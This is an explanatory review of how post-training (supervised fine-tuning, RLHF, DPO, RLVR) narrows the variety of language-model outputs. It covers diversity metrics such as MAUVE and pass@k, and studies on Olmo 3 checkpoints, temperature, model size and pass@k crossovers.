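Suppose people tell joke generator A's 100 jokes equally often, and a chatbot tells only three of them. Its precision is 1, because people tell all three jokes. Its recall is 0.03, because it can tell only 3 per cent of the jokes people tell. Another chatbot produces all 100 jokes and 300 strings of nonsense, all equally often. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25. A reader judging the outputs one at a time could estimate precision but not recall.

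Real texts rarely match exactly, so Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate the region that each distribution covers in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They use GPT-2 to embed 4,000 human texts and 4,000 model texts as points, and keep the dimensions that carry 90 per cent of the variation. They draw a ball around each human text that reaches to the fourth-nearest other human text, and these balls together form the human region. They build the model's region the same way. Precision is the share of the model's texts inside the human region, and recall is the share of human texts inside the model's region.

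Using more neighbours makes the balls larger and pushes both scores towards 1. The scores settle only at about 3,000 texts, far more than most studies of per-prompt diversity collect. A stray text gets a very large ball because its nearest neighbours are far away, so one odd output can make a model seem to cover many human texts that it would never write.

The definitions also do not account for frequency. Suppose a chatbot tells the scarecrow joke 99 per cent of the time and each of the other 99 jokes once in ten thousand replies. Its recall is 1 by definition, but an estimate from 4,000 samples would be lower because most of the rare jokes would not appear.

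Le Bronnec and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, Mistral and other models, using a collection of web pages called WebText as one of the references. The chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained versions, meaning that more of their output resembled human web text but it covered less of that text's range. This fits a loss of variety, though users may not miss some of what was lost. For example, if the reference contains advertisements and rambling forum posts, a model that stops writing them will have lower recall.

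### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines both kinds of difference into a single score. It sorts the human and model texts into clusters by their embeddings and treats the share of texts in each cluster as the distributions P and Q. It then mixes the two in varying proportions, R = w × P + (1 − w) × Q, and for each weight w between 0 and 1 plots a point with the coordinates

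exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c × KL(P‖R))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a constant. The first coordinate falls when the model produces texts that are rare in the reference, and the second falls when the model rarely produces texts that are common there. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 if P and Q are identical.

Le Bronnec and colleagues give an example in which the area does not show whether a set of texts is too narrow or too broad. Their reference contains news articles about world affairs and sport. One test set contains only world affairs, and another is divided evenly among world affairs, sport, business and technology. The two sets have almost identical MAUVE scores, although the first leaves out sport and the second adds two topics that are not in the reference.

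The reason is clearest in an idealised version with one cluster per topic and a reference split equally between the two topics. Swapping the coordinates of one curve then gives exactly the other, so the areas are equal. Precision and recall distinguish the two sets, because the narrow set has precision 1 and recall 0.5, while the broad set has precision 0.5 and recall 1. If post-training removes nonsense and narrows the rest, MAUVE may rise, fall or stay the same, and the score alone doesn't show which change occurred.

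### Tasks with a known distribution

Sometimes the task defines the reference, so nobody has to collect one. If many users ask a model to flip a fair coin, half should get heads. GX-Chen and colleagues ran this type of test when they had a model choose between 1 and 2 at random.

An evaluator can measure the error as the total variation distance between the model's distribution p and the target t:

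D = ½ × Σ |p(y) − t(y)|

D is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have no answers in common. If a model asked to flip a fair coin says "heads" 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.4. Chance also produces some distance in a finite sample, so 100 flips of a fair coin typically give a D of about 0.04.

A known target can also show that a model is too varied. The total of two dice has 11 possible values, but 7 comes up six times as often as 2, so the effective number of outcomes is 8.9. A model that picks evenly among the 11 totals has an effective number of 11. A diversity score would therefore rank the model above real dice, even though its D is 0.21.

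*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with post-trained ones on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. When asked for a random number, the post-trained models favoured 7. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player should be hard to predict, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

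Many questions define which answers are valid but not how often each should appear. "Name a US state" has 50 valid answers, and an evaluator can count how many of them a model gives. Even a model equally likely to give any state would name only about 32 different ones in 50 attempts, so the count should be compared with 32 rather than 50. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) treat coverage of the valid answers and agreement with a target distribution as separate goals. Their more than 90 tasks include numerical distributions and people's varied preferences. They found that current post-training can harm both coverage and agreement, but that further training on such tasks often improved them, sometimes beyond the base model.

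That last finding suggests that post-training doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs. But random numbers and lists of states are easy to train for, and a model could learn to flip a fair coin and still tell the same few jokes. An assistant that can run code could pass the coin test by calling a random number generator.

### Human text as a benchmark

For stories or conversation, the obvious reference is human writing. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared the output of six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with human text on five tasks, each with 10,000 examples: continuing a Wikipedia passage, translating news from French, summarising news, writing a story from a prompt and supplying the next line of a dialogue.

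They measured variety in vocabulary with distinct-n, using samples of fixed size so that longer outputs would not score lower. For content, they used mean embedding distance. For sentence structure, they used a program to turn each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which, then averaged the distance between trees.

The diversity of human writing varies greatly from task to task. Among the five tasks, people's dialogue lines had the least varied vocabulary and the most varied sentence structure, while their news summaries had the least varied structure and the most varied content. A low structure score for a model's summaries could therefore mean only that the model summarises as people do. Guo and colleagues plot the human score for each task beside the models' scores.

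The benchmark uses one output per prompt and measures diversity across prompts, so it can't detect a loss of diversity among outputs for the same prompt. The sampling settings, apparently a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, also make the models' outputs less varied than samples from their full distributions would be, and human text has no such settings.

Guo and colleagues also report that variety of vocabulary and content was positively correlated with quality, but the coefficients are less consistent. For stories, the correlation between quality and variety of vocabulary was −0.43, and for summaries, the correlation between quality and variety of content was about zero. Variety of structure was negatively correlated with quality on four of the five tasks. If each coefficient compares only six models, as seems likely, even the largest (−0.73) could be due to chance. The quality scores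 for stories, summaries and dialogue measure how closely an output relates to its input, which Guo and colleagues call only a proxy for quality.

### Which reference is right

The choice of reference can decide whether post-training appears to have helped or harmed a model. Suppose researchers ask people, a base model and its post-trained version to name one of four colours, and get these shares:

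| | Blue | Red | Green | Yellow | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Post-trained model | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 2.7 |

Post-training reduced D from 0.25 to 0.05 when people were the reference, a clear improvement, but raised it from 0 to 0.30 when the reference was an even spread over the valid answers. A researcher who took the base model as the reference would also be correct to report that a third of the variety was lost.

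The base model is the right comparison for finding out what post-training did, because the two models are otherwise the same. But its variety is a poor standard to aim for, since its outputs include broken programs and irrelevant text, and it may not give good answers in sensible proportions. A researcher who uses it has to work out how much of the lost variety was errors and how much was good alternative answers.

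Human writing is a better standard when the concern is that models will replace or influence human writers. HUSE, the measure that combines human ratings with a model's own probabilities, also takes human sentences as its reference. It is hard to decide which people to include. Guo and colleagues used stories by Reddit users, each usually by a different author, so they compared one model with many writers. A single novelist would also look narrow in that comparison. It still makes sense for a widely used assistant, because many people who would otherwise have written separately may now take their text from the same model. A perfect match with human writing isn't desirable either, since people also write false and abusive things.

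A full list of valid answers avoids both problems, but few tasks have one, and the list does not specify how often each answer should appear. An even spread suits a request for a random state but not a doctor's list of possible diagnoses, where common illnesses should come up more often than rare ones. It would also be a poor rule for a factual question to which most people give the same wrong answer.

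## Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training

Post-training is only one possible cause of an assistant's narrow range of answers. ChatGPT, for example, may have repeated 25 jokes because they were very common in its pretraining text. Comparing different companies' models does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

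To attribute a loss of variety to post-training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints from before and after a stage of training share the same architecture and the same earlier training, so any difference between their outputs must come from that stage or from how the researchers prompted and sampled the two models.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

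Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human choices between summaries. For general instructions, they used models that another team had built from the same base in much the same way. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 outputs from the fine-tuned model, but they concentrated on fine-tuning and RLHF because developers seldom generate so many outputs to keep only one.

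They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. They scored per-prompt diversity within each set of 16, and across-prompt diversity among the first outputs for all 500 prompts. For both, they used a measure of wording (EAD), embedding distance and a contradiction score.

RLHF substantially reduced per-prompt diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. On some measures, the RLHF models also tended to write more similar text across different prompts. But their answers were better, and their advantage grew when the test material was less like the training material, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing one output at a time with a reference answer.

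Both models in this comparison had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much variety that earlier stage had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) examined each step and found that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in the model's next-token predictions or in its finished outputs. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF also reduced diversity in most of its tests on newer models (Llama and Qwen). The paper's proposed training method scored higher than RLHF on both diversity and quality in every test, which suggests that some of the loss is avoidable.

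### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model, all three stages of Think, all three stages of Instruct, and six "RL-Zero" models that received reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times.

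The table shows how much of the base model's per-prompt embedding distance remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62 per cent of its semantic diversity at supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Instruct lost 38 per cent at supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points at DPO. Both ended with similar diversity. The effective number of answers in a set of 16, measured by the Vendi Score, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

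The 38 per cent figure for Instruct is easy to misread because the Olmo team started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Average diversity had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base model's level, and fine-tuning on Instruct's examples raised it to 62 per cent, or 38 per cent below the base model. This second round of the same method restored some diversity on average, but reduced it further on WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users, and IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check.

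Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. Two language models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but Instruct's examples also left out the written reasoning and added new kinds of task, and they were used to train a model whose outputs had already become less varied. No checkpoint shows how training the base model directly on Instruct's examples would have affected it.

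Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, isolated the effect of the data. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics a model saw in fine-tuning, the fewer it wrote about. The same happened when they varied the number of personas in the stories. This supports the explanation that narrow training data reduces diversity, at least for supervised fine-tuning on simple stories.

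The Olmo 3 results are weaker evidence about DPO as a method, because its effect depended on the training that came before it. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, which had little diversity left. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it by 37. The figures for each stage might be quite different if the stages were used in another order.

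Most of the RL-Zero models had improved very little, so their 93 per cent is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much. Their accuracy on the first attempt at a GSM8K problem was between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Extended training on code did greatly improve one RL-Zero model, raising its first-attempt success on the HumanEval programming tasks from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. The embedding distance among all its programs stayed near the base model's (0.439 compared with 0.411), but the distance among correct programs was lower (0.071 compared with 0.123).

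Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards remove more variety. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while one rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent. But the 99 per cent depends heavily on one coding task, CRUXEval, on which that model's embedding distance was twice the base model's. Without that task, its average would be about 93 per cent, the same as for the RL-Zero models as a group.

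### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Story writing shows the gain in quality and the loss of diversity most clearly. Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 500 story prompts. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to compare a story from each later checkpoint with one from the base model, presenting each pair in both orders so that position would not affect the result.

| Model | Wins against the base model | Effective number of stories in 16 | Embedding distance | Variety of wording (EAD) |
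|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6.9 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 2.9 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Think, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 93.1% | 3.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Instruct, final | 97.3% | 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| RL-Zero (range of six) | 49–55% | 6.7–7.0 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.29–0.40 |

A reader comparing one story from each model would almost always choose the final Think or Instruct model. But 16 stories from that model on the same prompt are equivalent to only 2.6 different stories, down from 6.9. The win rate can't reflect this loss because it compares one story from each model at a time.

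Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in win rate and most of the fall in the effective number of stories. In the Instruct line, the later stages further raised the win rate from 93.1 to 97.3 per cent and reduced the effective number of stories from 3.2 to 2.6. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the loss of diversity.

A measure of wording would have been misleading in a different way, because Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD may only mean that the final model stopped repeating itself within a story, since such repetition also lowers EAD.

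The final models' stories were individually better and much more alike, but the results don't show how many good kinds of story the base model could write, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost variety was worth having. Base models often drift off the subject or lose the thread, which also raises diversity scores. For mathematics and code, Karouzos and colleagues discarded the failures before measuring diversity, but they couldn't do this for stories, which have no correct answer. The RL-Zero models don't help answer this question, because they kept the base model's variety but wrote stories no better than the base model's.

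### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from a loss of variety among correct answers. They calculated the mean embedding distance among all 16 outputs, D_all, and then among the correct outputs only, D_correct. If post-training only removes errors, D_all falls and D_correct stays the same. If it also makes correct answers more alike, both fall. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

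[D_correct(base) − D_correct(final)] / [D_all(base) − D_all(final)]

For Instruct on IFEval, D_all fell by 0.195 and D_correct by 0.178, so about 91 per cent of the loss remained after removing answers that broke the instructions. The table shows the results of the same calculation on the distances Karouzos and colleagues report for the base and final Instruct models, alongside the shares they state in their discussion.

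| Task | D_all, base to final | D_correct, base to final | Share remaining, calculated | Share remaining, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
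| Python tasks (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Python tasks (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

In both sets of figures, nearly all of the loss on instructions was narrowing among acceptable answers, while nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from removing programs that failed. Small differences between the sets could arise if the stated shares average over more checkpoints. The gap for MBPP is too large to ignore, and Think's distances give a similar result, 65 per cent. The stated 38 per cent may be the share due to removed errors, since 38 is 100 minus 62. If so, post-training narrowed correct programs on MBPP about as much as it narrowed correct mathematics.

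The HumanEval result may rest on few correct programs from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues give the base model's success rate as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. At 1.6 per cent, only about 42 of its 2,624 programs would be correct. D_correct can also be computed only for problems with at least two correct outputs, so for a weak model it covers mainly easy problems. If easy problems allow fewer different solutions, the base model's D_correct is too low and the calculation understates how much variety post-training removed.

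Despite these uncertainties, the split explains how other researchers could reach more favourable conclusions about code. Shypula and colleagues found that the increase in working programs outweighed the greater repetition among them. The HumanEval results fit that account, but the instruction-following results don't, because the base model's acceptable answers were almost as varied as its answers overall.

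Less variety among correct answers also affects majority voting, in which a program collects several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. That contrast exaggerates the effect of diversity, because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that were both about 49 per cent accurate in algebra. An RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting. Think with its reasoning switched off gained 7, and its correct answers were only half as far apart as the RL-Zero model's.

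### Several viewpoints in one answer

On contested questions, each of a model's answers can cover more while the answers become more alike, as happened with the seaside-town model. Dhingra cites Lake, Choi and Durrett's *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) as evidence that current models tend to do this. "Overton" pluralism means a range of reasonable views within a single answer, and "distributional" pluralism means a range of views across repeated answers.

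Suppose there are ten reasonable views on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A base model argues for one of them at random each time, and its post-trained version always sets out the same four. The number of different views that a reader meets depends on how many answers they read:

| Answers read | Base model, on average | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
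| 20 | 8.8 | 4 |

After one answer, the post-trained model seems four times as broad as it was before post-training. The earlier model needs five answers to cover as many views, and the loss of six views shows only after more than five. Those six are lost because the post-trained model always chooses the same four, not because it puts several views in each answer. If it chose four of the ten at random each time, five answers would cover about nine of them.

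The four-view answer is probably more useful to most people who ask a question once. The loss matters more across everyone who asks, because they all get the same four views.

The same pattern makes embedding distance hard to interpret. On PRISM, which covers contested political and moral questions, Think's distance fell by 78 per cent and its effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. GPT-4.1 mini nevertheless preferred Think's answer to the base model's in 93.7 per cent of comparisons. Answers to these questions averaged more than 700 words across the 13 models, long enough to cover several views, and sixteen balanced overviews of the same debate would be very close together in embedding space. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can detect that a distribution has narrowed but can't identify which perspectives it has lost. To find out, an evaluator would have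 to list the views in each answer and check whether the combined list grows as more answers are added.

### Temperature and other changes at the time of use

Users could recover the lost variety themselves if a higher temperature restored it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they varied temperature only for the base model. That test checks whether their choice of 0.6 distorted the base model's scores, not what a higher temperature would do for an assistant.

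Springer and colleagues tested models they had post-trained themselves, with up to 2.5 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. As the temperature of a conventionally fine-tuned model rose, a language model rated its stories lower, and beyond some point the stories stopped becoming more varied. This agrees with D K and Hatzel's finding that temperature did little to make stories more varied, and with Verine and colleagues' analysis of why coverage eventually falls.

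Temperature is a poor remedy because it acts on every token, while a story's main choices may depend on only a few. Suppose a post-trained model is about to choose a setting and gives "forest" a probability of 0.97 and "harbour" 0.03. At each of 900 other steps, 1,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 0.0001. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 has these effects:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.3 |
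|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harbour | 3% | 6.5% |
| Unsuitable tokens per story, on average | 0.09 | 3.7 |

The chance of the rarer setting roughly doubles, while errors become about 40 times as common. A top-p cut-off of 0.95 would block the unsuitable tokens, but at a temperature of 1 it would also block the harbour, because the probability of "forest" alone exceeds 0.95. Combining the cut-off with the higher temperature would keep the harbour and block the errors, but about 15 of every 16 stories would still take place in a forest.

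The example also shows a limit of comparing all models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as Karouzos and colleagues did. These settings can remove more options from a post-trained model than from its base model, because the post-trained model puts more of its probability on a single token. The difference they measured might therefore be smaller at a temperature of 1, but it would probably not disappear, since Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1 and still found a substantial loss of diversity from RLHF.

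Users can sometimes also switch off the written reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues did this by giving Think an empty block where its reasoning would go, so that it answered at once. This recovered no diversity on most of their tasks, but it did on summaries, even though they report no recovery on any task. On Reddit posts, Think's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. The more varied summaries were also much worse. On the Reddit posts, Think's win rate against reference summaries fell from 38 to 12.5 per cent.

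Changing the prompt helps more. Springer and colleagues asked assistants to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation. Both requests increased variety, especially the second, but neither raised it to the level of the base models.

### Larger models

One might expect larger models to lose less variety, because they store more knowledge. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their developers' official assistants at four sizes in each of two families: Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Every story began with "Once upon a time", to give the base models text to continue. A language model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as its location, genre and main character's name. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the eight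 results.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones, so the gap between them grew with model size. Springer and colleagues credit *NoveltyBench* with first reporting this trend for ordinary requests. They found that it mostly persisted when they asked models to brainstorm or write several stories at once, though the stories that Llama assistants wrote together were about equally varied at all model sizes.

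They attribute this to larger models reproducing the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of content. In their own training runs, models that were better at predicting held-out fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples also reduced variety.

Official assistants don't isolate the effect of size, because a developer may post-train its large and small models differently. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves offer better control, since all received the same fine-tuning examples. These are their average entropies for stories:

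| Parameters | Base model | After ordinary fine-tuning | Loss | After fine-tuning with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 | 8.30 |

The loss of diversity was larger at 1 and 2.5 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, but it did not grow steadily with size, and the fine-tuned models were about equally varied at the smallest and largest sizes. Results from three small models can't confirm or rule out a trend that appeared across sizes up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence that larger assistants lose more diversity is therefore suggestive, and it doesn't cover models above 72 billion parameters.

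The last column of the table comes from a method designed to preserve variety from pretraining. During pretraining, Springer and colleagues placed short tags before each passage describing its content, such as its topic or location. During fine-tuning, they trained the model on the answers but almost never on the tags. When the finished model writes a story, it first generates tags much as it learned to in pretraining, then writes a story to match them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this avoided about 85 per cent of the loss of variety. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 62.3 per cent, compared with 62.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the loss of variety was unnecessary for performance on those tests.

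The method works best if the developer plans for it before pretraining. The full method raised the entropy of the model with 1 billion parameters from 6.64 to 7.67. When Springer and colleagues used tags only during fine-tuning, the entropy reached 7.06, a gain less than half as large.

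## Uses in which narrowing becomes visible

Some uses of a generator require many outputs and fail if those outputs are too alike. For example, a program that makes a hundred attempts at a problem gains nothing from the last ninety-nine if they all repeat the mistake in the first. Such uses work as corpus-level evaluations even if nobody intended them as tests, although they can also fail for reasons other than sameness.

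### Repeated attempts at a problem

When a program can check answers, it can make many attempts and keep one that succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves six of them 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other four.

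| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is nearly five times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the original model overtakes it at nine attempts. The trained model fails every attempt at four of the problems, so more attempts no longer help on those.

For a single problem, pass@k always rises with p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so a post-trained model can score below its base model only if it has become worse at some problems. Average accuracy hides these losses because gains on other problems outweigh them. An evaluator who ran both models many times on each problem and compared the success rates separately would see the losses without calculating pass@k. Pass@k also ignores differences among correct answers, so a model that solves each problem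 the same way every time gets a perfect score.

### The crossover and the dispute over it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 given enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

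Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but does not teach it to solve new ones. They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 821 held-out problems as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

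The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four.

Some results in this study don't fit its claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones, though the differences are small. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the same held-out problems. All six did so on MATH500, an easier set on which every model scored above 96 per cent.

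Lucky guesses could produce a crossover, because a model that guesses more widely will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better but still fell behind, so its lower randomness was only part of the cause.

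Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a similar pattern late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, their model's average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. They point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256 but continues to concentrate the model's answers.

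### Is the crossover real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, argues that many published crossovers could be due to chance. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't separate evidence. Yang therefore requires statistical support for both an early lead and a later deficit. Nine public RLVR models were tested at the usual length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly; none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Some of the others may still have had a crossover, since 1,000 problems may be too few to detect a small one.

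Length limits can also create or hide a crossover. An attempt that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as a failure, and models often write longer solutions before RLVR than after it. One starting model and its trained version, DeepScaleR, were tested on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out on 31 per cent of attempts and DeepScaleR on 12 per cent, and their curves did not cross. At 16,000 the curves crossed, but the crossover could have been due to chance. At 32,000 the crossover had statistical support.

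Yang then tested four models at the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their common starting model somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. For the two models with 7 billion parameters, the evidence did not support a loss up to 128 attempts, though they might have fallen behind with more.

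One of the smaller models was ProRL, built by Liu and colleagues. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argued in reply to Yue and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead. On Yang's problems, ProRL did not stay ahead. The subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* makes the opposite claim, that every gain in pass@1 brings a loss in pass@k. If that means a lower benchmark score at many attempts, the MATH500 results and Yang's larger models do not support it.

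Yang also trained several versions of one base model under controlled conditions and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. For stories, however, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety in Olmo 3. Training on examples can evidently add solutions that a model lacked while making its answers more alike in other respects.

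### Which problems a model loses

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the crossover by problem difficulty. On easy problems, concentrating on the most likely answers helps, while problems at the edge of a model's ability need more variety. Yang's results show that difficulty alone does not explain which problems a model loses. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none.

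Yang found that RLVR improved performance on hard problems on average. When given many attempts, however, the trained model did worse than the starting model because of the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that only the starting model had solved. More than 99 per cent of the trained model's attempts at these problems ended normally with an answer, so neither the length limit nor poor formatting can explain the failures. Instead, the attempts converged on the same wrong answer. Both of the smaller models in Yang's test still beat their starting model at one attempt, because gains on other problems outweighed these losses.

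Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR also adds new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. The paper also attributes much of the gain from short training to better formatting, so a jump in pass@1 can overstate the improvement in reasoning.

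Chen, Zheng and colleagues, on the other hand, found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though more problems were lost than gained. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77 per cent of the time. Their stronger evidence is that training only on problems the model had failed eight times in a row raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

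When models use tools, the crossover can also go the other way, with the trained model overtaking the base model as attempts increase. In one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model scored 36.3 per cent at one attempt and the trained model 33.5 per cent. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64. The paper concludes that training let the model solve problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to establish that. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always trade coverage for reliability. In mathematics, however, several careful tests do find a loss of coverage, and it seems to grow when training continues after pass@1 has levelled off.

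### Many attempts, one correct answer

A model can have perfect pass@k and still be of little use to someone who wants alternatives. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* tests for this with ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several valid solutions. The problems include colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, writing Python programs and choosing ingredients within constraints. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents, so different wordings of the same solution count as one.

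The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five types of problem, using three versions of RLVR. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, its correct answers became less varied. It solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one version of RLVR.

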